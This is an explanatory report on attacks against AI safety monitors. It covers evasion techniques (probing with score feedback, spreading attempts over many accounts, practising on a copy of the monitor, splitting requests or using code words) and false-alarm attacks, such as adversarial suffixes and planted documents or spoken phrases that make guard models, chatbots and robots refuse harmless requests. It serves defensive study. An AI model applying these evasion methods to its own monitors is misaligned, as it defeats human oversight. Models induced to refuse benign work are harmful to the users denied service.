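# Evasion and False-Alarm Flooding as Attacks on AI Safety Monitors

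## How a monitor turns scores into alerts, and two ways to attack it

A safety monitor is a classifier, an AI model or a set of rules that scores content or behaviour and flags whatever looks harmful. Spam filters do this for email, intrusion detection systems for network traffic and computer logs, and moderation systems for social media posts. Many companies that run AI chatbots also put a separate guard model in front of the chatbot to check each request and block the dangerous ones.

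An attacker can make a monitor fail in two ways. Evasion means getting harmful content scored so low that no alert goes off. In a false-alarm attack, the attacker gets harmless content flagged, hoping to exhaust alert reviewers, block other users or discredit the monitor. Evasion has had most of the attention. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), which describes a false-alarm attack on monitors that screen images, reports that research on guard models has largely overlooked deliberate false alarms. It makes sense to study the two attacks together, because the easy remedy for too many alerts is to make the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it easier to evade.

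### From score to alert

A monitor reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot and scores how harmful it looks. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, a conversation that scores 0.83 triggers an alert.

Real systems often have more than one threshold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes one example, SpamBayes, a spam filter that researchers have used to test attacks. The filter learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam, then combines the values for all the words in a new message into one score. It labels the message spam if the score is above the higher of two thresholds, legitimate if it is below the lower one, and "unsure" if it is in between.

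Systems respond to alerts in different ways. A system may block the item immediately, queue it for closer review by a person or a slower second-stage system, or count the alert against the user's account, which is suspended after enough alerts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST on attacks against machine learning, gives a real example of a queue, in which a commercial detector of phishing pages sends the pages it can't classify with confidence to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. The guide also lists banning users as a possible response to attacks on chatbots.

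An alert queue is useful only up to its review capacity, which is the number of alerts that people or second-stage systems can examine properly in a given time. Four other quantities determine how many alerts arrive and how useful they are.

- The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags.
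- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, before any monitoring.
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern something harmful.

Precision depends on the monitor's true and false positive rates at a particular threshold and on the base rate in the traffic, so the monitor's test results alone are not enough to calculate it.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Improving one without worsening the other requires a better monitor, and current guard models have much room to improve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models and found that none had low rates of both missed harmful prompts and wrongly blocked benign ones. Granite-3.2-5B, one of the stricter models, still missed 51% of the harmful prompts and blocked 34% of the benign ones.

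### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Suppose also that its monitor flags 90% of the harmful conversations (the true positive rate) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (the false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
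| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%, so reviewers open about eleven false alarms for every real one. If they can review 1,200 alerts a day, they can still get through all 1,090, with room for about 110 more. The service catches 90 harmful conversations and misses 10.

The example favors the defender by assuming a false positive rate of one in a thousand, which is hard to achieve. At the Granite guard model's rate of 34%, the same traffic would produce about 340,000 false alerts a day, more than any review team could handle. Granite's rate may be lower on everyday conversations, since the benign test prompts need not resemble them and are probably harder to judge.

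### Why most alerts are false even with no attacker

An 8% precision looks like the mark of a bad monitor, but the cause is mostly arithmetic. With *b* for the base rate, *TPR* for the true positive rate and *FPR* for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = (*b* × *TPR*) / (*b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*)

When harm is rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is almost 1. A small false positive rate then applies to nearly all the traffic, while a high true positive rate applies to almost none of it. People judging such cases by intuition tend to ignore *b*, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

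In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out what this means for security monitors. He starts with a medical example in which an illness affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

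He then imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 0.001%, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 0.1% lowers the share much more, to around 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

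In the chatbot example, too, a perfect true positive rate would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%. As a rule of thumb, most alerts are false whenever the false positive rate is larger than the base rate multiplied by the true positive rate. That product is 0.009% in this example, so the false positive rate would have to fall about elevenfold before half the alerts were real.

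Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, and he conceded that figures for real intrusions were hard to get. The result also depends on what one counts. The base rate changes if an operator scores whole accounts instead of single conversations, or monitors only traffic that another signal has already marked as suspicious. Either change can shrink the problem a lot but not remove it. More frequent attacks would also raise the base rate, but Axelsson remarks that an installation where 30% of activity was intrusive would have a serious problem of its own.

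Because harmful conversations are rare, successful evasion is also very hard to notice afterward. In the example, 10 of the nearly one million unflagged conversations are harmful, or about 1 in 100,000. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding even a single harmful one. A false-alarm attack does produce alerts, but reviewers could mistake them for the thousand false alerts that occur every day anyway.

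### Naming the attacks

The usual vocabulary for attacks on learning systems comes from a group at Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), and mostly the same team extended the scheme in 2010.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks along three axes, which it treats as independent, giving at least eight classes. The first axis is influence. In a causative attack, which most later writers call poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which the monitor learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker looks for weaknesses in the finished classifier. The second axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful items through as false negatives, whereas an availability attack stops the system from serving its legitimate users. The third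 axis is specificity, which ranges from an attack on one particular message to an attack on any message.

The meaning of "availability" changed between the two papers. In 2006 it meant causing so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system became unusable. By 2010 it meant denial of service, "usually via false positives". Huang and colleagues use both wordings within a page of each other. The 2010 definition is the one that matches a false-alarm attack.

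The extended paper also uses the axes to define a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender first chooses a learning method. An exploratory attacker then chooses only what to send to the trained classifier, while a causative attacker also influences the training data and therefore the classifier. The other two axes determine whether the defender's losses come from false negatives or false positives, and whether they involve a few items or a broad range.

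Spam filtering has simple examples of both attacks. A spammer who wants to evade the filter swaps telltale sales words for rarer synonyms until the message passes. This is limited because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less, and the spammer needs a way to find out whether the message arrived. An attacker who wants false positives can send spam padded with words from ordinary mail. Once the filter has trained on these messages, it associates the ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate email. With this attack, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless while controlling 1% of its training messages (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008).

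That second example relies on poisoning, but an attacker could also try to cause false alarms in a finished monitor, without access to its training. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues thought such attacks on learning systems were uncommon, and suspected that anyone who wanted to deny service without touching the training data had easier ways to do it. In their spam example for this class, the attacker floods the victim's inbox without fooling the filter, by sending spam with the victim's address as the sender. The victim then receives the bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints.

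They also sketched a case closer to a false-alarm attack. Some network defences automatically block any machine that launches an intrusion, so an attacker could send intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine. The defence would correctly detect the intrusions but misidentify their source and block the legitimate machine.

The judgement that these attacks are rare now looks outdated. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes images that look harmless to people but set off guard models. When unsuspecting users include the images in ordinary requests, the guard model refuses those requests. Guard models presumably made these attacks more attractive, because triggering a monitor that can refuse any request to a service is a convenient way to deny that service.

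NIST's 2025 guide (Vassilev et al.) classifies attacks by what the attacker wants rather than by the direction of the error. It keeps the categories of integrity and availability, and adds privacy and, for generative AI, misuse. An availability attack disrupts other people's access to a system, and an integrity attack makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. The guide uses "evasion" for any change to an input that shifts its classification to a class the attacker chooses. Disguising a harmful image as harmless and making a harmless image look harmful are therefore both evasion.

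The guide also groups together poisoning attacks that cause opposite errors. Under availability, it lists both spam poisoning that raises false positives and the poisoning of detectors in industrial plants so that real attacks go unnoticed, which causes false negatives. This isn't wrong, and classifying attacks by the attacker's goal may well be better for securing AI systems in general, but it is awkward for monitors. The guide's index has no entry for deliberate false alarms, and a defender who reads "robust to evasion" in a test report cannot tell which kind of error the testers tried to cause. Using "evasion" only for getting harmful content scored below the threshold avoids this confusion.

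### What a false-alarm attacker wants

An evader usually wants to get harmful content past the monitor. An attacker who triggers false alarms may have any of several goals, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about another.

The attacker may want to exhaust the reviewers. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, ATLAS, describes an adversary who sends junk data to increase the number of detections, so that analysts waste time correcting them. The entry also covers attacks through AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf. An attacker can make an agent generate masses of minor events that each need a person's approval.

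An alert flood is an attack of this sort that triggers more alerts than anyone can review. It consists of bait alerts, which the attacker triggers on purpose with harmless content. The attacker does not care whose content the monitor flags or whether the reviewers eventually recognize the bait, as long as recognizing it takes time. The number of alerts needed depends on the reviewers' spare capacity, which about 110 extra alerts a day would use up in the chatbot example. A system that blocks automatically without human review has no reviewer capacity to exhaust.

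Flooding reviewers with false alarms can also have the same result as evasion. If the monitor flags a harmful conversation but nobody reads the alert, the attacker succeeds without having to fool the monitor.

Getting somebody else blocked takes far fewer false alerts, and one well-placed alert may be enough. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who gets customers' traffic to a rival's web shop blocked as intrusions. Huang and colleagues imagine a business owner who uses a competitor's spam filter to keep orders from reaching the competitor. The attack works only if the attacker can make the alert implicate the victim, for example by forging the victim's address or planting an image that the victim will use, and if the system acts on the alert before anyone checks it.

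Careful human review therefore protects against this attack, but alert floods target that same review. If an operator tries to avoid wrongful blocks by sending every alert to a person first, attackers gain more from a flood.

Discrediting the monitor is slower. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes adversarial inputs that reduce confidence in a system over time, until the organisation spends money trying to repair it and goes back to doing the work by hand. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues considered an attacker who degrades an intrusion detector until the administrators switch it off. Huang and colleagues explain why a spammer would do this to a filter: a user who keeps losing legitimate mail is likely to disable it, and then sees the advertisements. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* raises a similar concern that frustrated users might turn off a chatbot's safety mechanisms.

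Flooding works only if people notice the false alarms, blame the monitor for them, and have the power to disable, loosen or ignore it. If they find out that an attacker is behind the alarms, they will presumably blame the monitor less.

Reviewers may start to ignore alerts even when they have time to check them all. At its best setting, Axelsson's installation produces about three alarms a day, which one security officer could easily investigate. Axelsson still believed that, if precision was low, the officer would soon learn to ignore them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited a 1948 text on burglar alarms that advises breaking in during normal operation, because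 staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax about a real one.

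## Evasion: keeping harmful content below the threshold

An evader starts with content that the monitor would flag, changes its surface form while trying to keep its effect, and submits it. If the monitor blocks it, the evader tries a different change, using the monitor's responses to guide the search. Attackers look for ways past network sensors in much the same way. Someone who can tamper with a monitor's training data may be able to plant a backdoor and skip most of the search, but ordinary evasion needs only the access that any user has.

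*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalized the evasion problem. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who knew the classifier perfectly, but Lowd and Meek asked how an attacker could learn just enough about it to evade it. The attacker starts with an intended message, and every change makes it less useful to them. The goal is a version that the classifier accepts and that loses little of its usefulness.

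Disguise has a drawback in AI misuse too, because it can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined two disguises in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, both of the kind that attackers had used against the monitors on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions in a hard science test correctly, but only 32% under one disguise and 49% under the other. An evader may therefore get past the monitor but receive wrong answers. The difference between the two disguises is worrying, though, because it suggests that a patient evader could find one that reduces accuracy less.

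### What makes the search cheap

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a harmful request scores 0.95. If the service shows its scores, the evader can see that an edit lowered the score to 0.93, keep that edit and build on it. If the service only blocks or answers, it blocks both versions, and the evader cannot tell whether an edit helped until the score falls below the threshold.

Unlimited attempts help even an evader who learns nothing from failure. If a share *p* of all disguised versions gets through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a monitor stops 99.9% of versions, *p* is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. Real evaders should do better because they learn from failure.

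One success can be enough because the evader can reuse it, at least until the defender notices. Each failed attempt may trigger an alert, so a careful evader would rather practice somewhere else or spread the attempts over many accounts.

Evasion is also easier when there is only one detector to fool. If two detectors each miss 10% of disguised versions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same versions, the second detector catches nothing extra.

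### Good words in spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek measured the effort of finding words that get spam past a filter. They trained two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Like SpamBayes, both score a message by its words. They add up weights that are positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The attacker leaves the advertisement unchanged and adds "good words", those with negative weights, until the total falls below the threshold.

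Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed this high rate partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then calculated how many good words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Test messages, accepting any good words | 59 words, about 3,100 tests | 20 words, about 4,300 tests |
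| Test messages, looking for the best words | 29 words, about 62,000 tests | 9 words, about 69,000 tests |

An attacker who couldn't run tests had to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made things worse for the attacker, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in news articles or other public text but rare in spam worked well.

In the tests, the filter revealed only whether it had blocked a message. Lowd and Meek therefore found a message so close to the threshold that one word could change the result, then tried dictionary words on it. Hiding the score meant the search took more tests, but did not prevent it. If the filter had also returned exact scores, one test per word would have revealed every weight. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, that would have taken about a third of the tests that the best-words attack needed.

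Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker gains from it. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests would be reasonable to get ten million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but nine well-chosen words defeated it. Accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well a monitor will withstand an attack. Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10%, which made the filters easier to evade.

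They considered making the filter's answers slightly random, but an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the attacks that used test messages cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on examples of the attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. However, the new attacks used the same methods as the examples, so the experiment shows that retraining can stop a known attack but provides little evidence about attacks that use different methods. Retraining also gives attackers a reason to corrupt the training data.

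### Making the search expensive

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes evasion from Google's perspective. One spammer hid the names of reputable web domains in a part of the email that Gmail did not display. This was a good-word attack in which the reader never saw the added names, so they did not weaken the advertisement. Criminals could also buy services that tested malicious files against all the antivirus products before release.

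Bursztein recommends three countermeasures. The first is to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and as late as possible, which rules out detailed error codes and confidence values. The second is to limit probing, for instance by restricting how much each account or internet address can submit. The third is to combine different kinds of detector. Gmail's included a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep learning classifier, so a spammer had to get past all of them at once.

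These defenses are sensible, but they have drawbacks. Vague feedback also keeps legitimate users from learning why the monitor blocked them. Bursztein notes that limits on probing created a busy black market in fake accounts and hijacked computers. With a limit of 100 test messages per account, the less thorough search against the maximum entropy filter would take 43 accounts and the more thorough one about 690. The limit works if accounts are expensive or if the defender can tell that the same person controls them.

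Limits on a service also fail if the attacker can buy the same monitor and practice on it in private. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI safety monitors. One of them, a commercial product called Jev, costs about four cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input. It is also fast, so an automated search for evasions ran about eight times faster against it. The search still succeeded less often against Jev than against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (5 of 50 requests versus 11), though a difference that small could be due to chance.

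### Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the most detailed published measurements of evasion against AI monitors come from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

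They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need many reliable answers and could not tell good ones from bad, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would not be enough.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That rate is too high for a public service, so the red-teaming result is weak evidence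 of how well a usable monitor would withstand attack.

For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, they described harmless content in more detail and reset the two thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a set of longer conversations. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

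The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The false positive rate also depends on the range of weapons covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range, the rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so users who ask them are affected more than the average suggests.

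The 4.4% measures success against a fixed set of attacks, but people can adapt their attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the same project, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

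Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points seem to me fair descriptions of the test, but a real attacker would have more than a week.

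### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could evade detection by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in code words. A classifier that reads only the request or only the answer can miss both attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It cut the rate of serious successful attacks by about half but needed 50% more computing power.

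A two-stage design made up for that overhead. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Since the first stage never refuses anything, its false positives use some computing time but don't bother users, so its threshold can be low. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations Claude already computes. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

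The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each design. An attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious attacks found | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
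| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running the model. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak.

The saving in computing power is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests. Participants in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

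The evidence for combining detectors is better. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe and a separate classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. This pair also did better than a pair of separate classifiers, whose scores were more similar to each other. Cunningham and colleagues set every combination to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of conversations, so the improvement did not come from refusing more of them.

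### What less evasion costs in false alarms

On a service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, the 2025 prototype would refuse about 440,000. The improved 2025 version would add about 3,800 refusals, and the 2026 system would refuse about 500 conversations, some of them correctly. A better monitor can evidently reduce both evasion and false alarms at once.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the progress. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. Adding the probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, although the measurements come from different periods.

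Li and colleagues found a similar tension when comparing products. They reworded harmful requests so they seemed to ask for something milder. GPT-6 Astra then let through 56% of the requests it had originally blocked, while Jev let through 9%. But Jev also flagged 27% of benign requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the five general-purpose language models in the test. Li and colleagues attribute both results to Jev's strictness. They add that letting a reworded request through is not always a mistake, since a mild answer may do little harm.

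A monitor could also resist rewording without being strict. GLM-5.1, a general-purpose model, flagged 12% of benign requests and let through 15% of reworded harmful ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from Jev's 9%. It took about 24 seconds per decision, compared with 0.7 for Jev. Jev was less robust on phishing emails, where forged notes claiming that an earlier check had cleared the message caused it to let through up to 29% of the emails it had previously flagged.

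The trade-off is sharpest when a defender has to close a particular gap quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some benign requests at first. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier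 flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In August, by contrast, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company redrew the line between allowed and forbidden content and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but evasion rates measured before and after the change would give stronger assurance.

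Other monitors only send conversations to review. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds and assigns a priority for human review. At a 1% false positive rate, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the stronger classifier is the standard, an evasion that fools both would not show up in these figures. If users never see the assessment, an evader can't use it to search for evasions. But at a million conversations a day, a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false flags a day, over eight times what the reviewers in the earlier example could handle, unless another automated stage sorts them first.

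## Making harmless content set off an AI monitor

An attacker can push harmless content above a monitor's threshold in two ways. One is to send content that openly resembles a violation, such as a harmless question full of alarming words. The other is to alter ordinary content too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier misclassifies it.

An attacker needs little skill to set off a monitor with harmless content that openly resembles harmful content, because monitors such as the Granite guard model already block many harmless prompts when no one is trying to trick them. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text among the documents supplied to a language model can make it refuse a harmless question.

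Hidden alterations require an automated search and usually a copy of the monitor to run it on. Attackers can also cause false positives by tampering with the monitor's training data, as in *Rapid Poison* (2026), but most of the attacks below target a monitor that has already been trained.

### Alterations tuned to one guard model

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) gave an early demonstration with text in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They mainly attacked Llama Guard, a family of guard models whose weights anyone can download. Their search starts with an openly harmful request and repeatedly swaps and deletes pieces of it, favoring versions that are shorter and less like the original but still make the guard flag the harmless requests they are attached to. The result is a short string with no clear meaning. Adding about 30 characters of English words to the end of harmless requests made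 Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them. When the search had to avoid a list of toxic words, the strings grew to about 49 characters but worked just as well.

Many programs wrap a user's question in a template stored on the user's computer. An attacker can tamper with this template by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a bad one. The service then refuses nearly every request the user sends. An attacker with that much access could break the program instead, but refusals are harder to trace to an attacker. Once the victim suspects the template, replacing it ends the attack.

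Attackers who could not see the guard's weights did less well. By adding text at the end, they still blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3, but at most 16% on GPT-4o. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o 0.7% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning protected it, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not normally reason at length before answering. All these models are now old, so the 97% is not an estimate for current guards.

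Two jailbreak defenses made the attack less successful, but on ordinary data they also cut the guard's true positive rate to below 30% and raised its false positive rate above 10%. An operator who adopted either one to stop false alarms would have let most harmful requests through.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi and colleagues attacked guards that screen images. Their attacker posts altered photos of everyday scenes on public websites, and the guard blocks people who use those photos in ordinary requests. The attacker needs no access to anyone's computer but must have the guard's weights, which is realistic only for guards that anyone can download.

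The attacker cannot know what users will ask about a photo, so an alteration that works with only one question has little use. Shi and colleagues therefore altered each photo to move the guard's internal representation of it toward those of many unsafe images, so that the photo would seem unsafe whatever the question. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe image as a reference and 82% of the time with 50.

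They tested 100 photos from each of two collections, with realistic requests that had not been used in the search. At the larger of two alteration sizes, the success rate ranged from 76% to 86% across four guard models (the paper's abstract gives 84%). Simple image processing gave little protection. In a test with the smaller alterations, JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing reduced it to 61%.

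The attacker could also choose which category the monitor reported. About 80% of altered photos made Llama Guard's image version report the chosen one, either violent crime or sex-related crime. Such a false report could hurt a user more than a refusal would, if the service counts serious violations against the account.

The guards flagged almost none of the unaltered photos. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this is because Shi and colleagues had removed photos that a guard already flagged and replaced requests that caused false alarms. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the alteration, but the low rate does not show that guards rarely block harmless content.

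The main limit on the attack is that photos altered to fool one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for a business that wants to disrupt a competitor without affecting its own guard, but it also means the attacker must know which guard the target uses. A service could probably stop most of these false alarms by blocking content only when two different guards flag it, though an evader would then have to fool only one of the two.

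### Content that resembles a real danger

False alarms that imitate real danger carry over between models much better, presumably because models have learned to treat similar things as dangerous. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. The attacker uploads one document to a source that accepts outside contributions, such as a wiki or forum. The document matches an expected question closely enough to be retrieved, and it presents the answer as illegal or unsafe to discuss. The model, which acts as its own monitor because there is no separate guard, then declines to answer.

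The attacker develops the document on a substitute system and needs no access to the target. Across nine models and three sets of questions, the attack blocked an average of 62% of questions, even after a filter had screened new documents for hidden instructions. The best competing method in each test averaged 37%. Without the filter, documents developed on the small Llama-3-8B model blocked 83% of questions in one set when the target was the much stronger GPT-5.2.

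Some of the 62% may not strictly be false alarms, because Li, Wang and colleagues counted any response in which the model declined or said it was unable to answer, though they excluded questions it could not answer before the attack. The attacker also needs a new document for each question, so the method is better suited to blocking answers to particular questions than to shutting down a whole service.

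None of the defenses worked consistently. A fake-news detector reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 76% to 54% on one set of questions, but only from 69% to 67% on another. Having the system double-check its refusals barely helped, because the planted document gave a plausible reason for refusing.

Robots have a similar weakness. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a household robot controlled by a language model that receives a camera image and a transcript of nearby speech. The attacker adds a short safety-sounding phrase to the transcript, for instance by playing it through a loudspeaker hidden in the room. The robot stops working, so its owner loses the use of it. The attacker can use ordinary emergency phrases and needs neither access to the model nor optimized text.

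Steinberg and Gal tried single phrases, repeated phrases and combinations of different ones. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot stopped when they used the six most effective phrases.

| Phrases heard | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 74% | 65% | 38% | 70% |
| The same phrase three times | 80% | 59% | 29% | 43% |
| Three different phrases | 98% | 96% | 79% | 90% |

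Repeating the same warning helped little and often hurt, while using different warnings helped a great deal. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That would be reasonable if the warnings were independent, but the transcript doesn't show that they all came from the same loudspeaker. Claims that could be checked on camera tended to work less well than a claim about a fault inside the machine.

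One defense is to tell the model to distrust what it hears. This reduced the average stopping rate for the five most effective phrases from 68% to 12%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, which makes the robot unsafe for the people around it.

With this instruction, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials but did something else unproductive in another 88%, usually acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its task. The 98% total overstates the attack's effect because it was only 31.5 percentage points above the disruption rate without an attack.

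Steinberg and Gal tested whether safety training causes this weakness. They used a version of Qwen3-VL from which other developers had removed much of the safety training, and it stopped about as often as the original (14.5% versus 13.8% of trials). In that model, at least, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying who is speaking before the words reach the model, though they did not test this. The approach seems promising because a fake warning can use exactly the same words as a real one.

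### Making a correct classifier discredit its detector

RedHerring aims to make people distrust a monitor, whereas the attacks described so far aim to block something. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website with two automated checks. A classifier decides whether a post is acceptable, and a second model, the attack detector, looks for signs that someone has altered the post to fool the classifier. If the detector raises an alert, a human moderator sees the post and both verdicts.

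The RedHerring attack sets off the detector while the classifier stays correct, unlike ordinary evasion, which tries to make the classifier wrong. A moderator who opens one of these bait alerts finds an acceptable post that the classifier correctly accepted, and concludes that the detector is unreliable. The moderators lose time, and the company may replace the detector or stop using detectors altogether.

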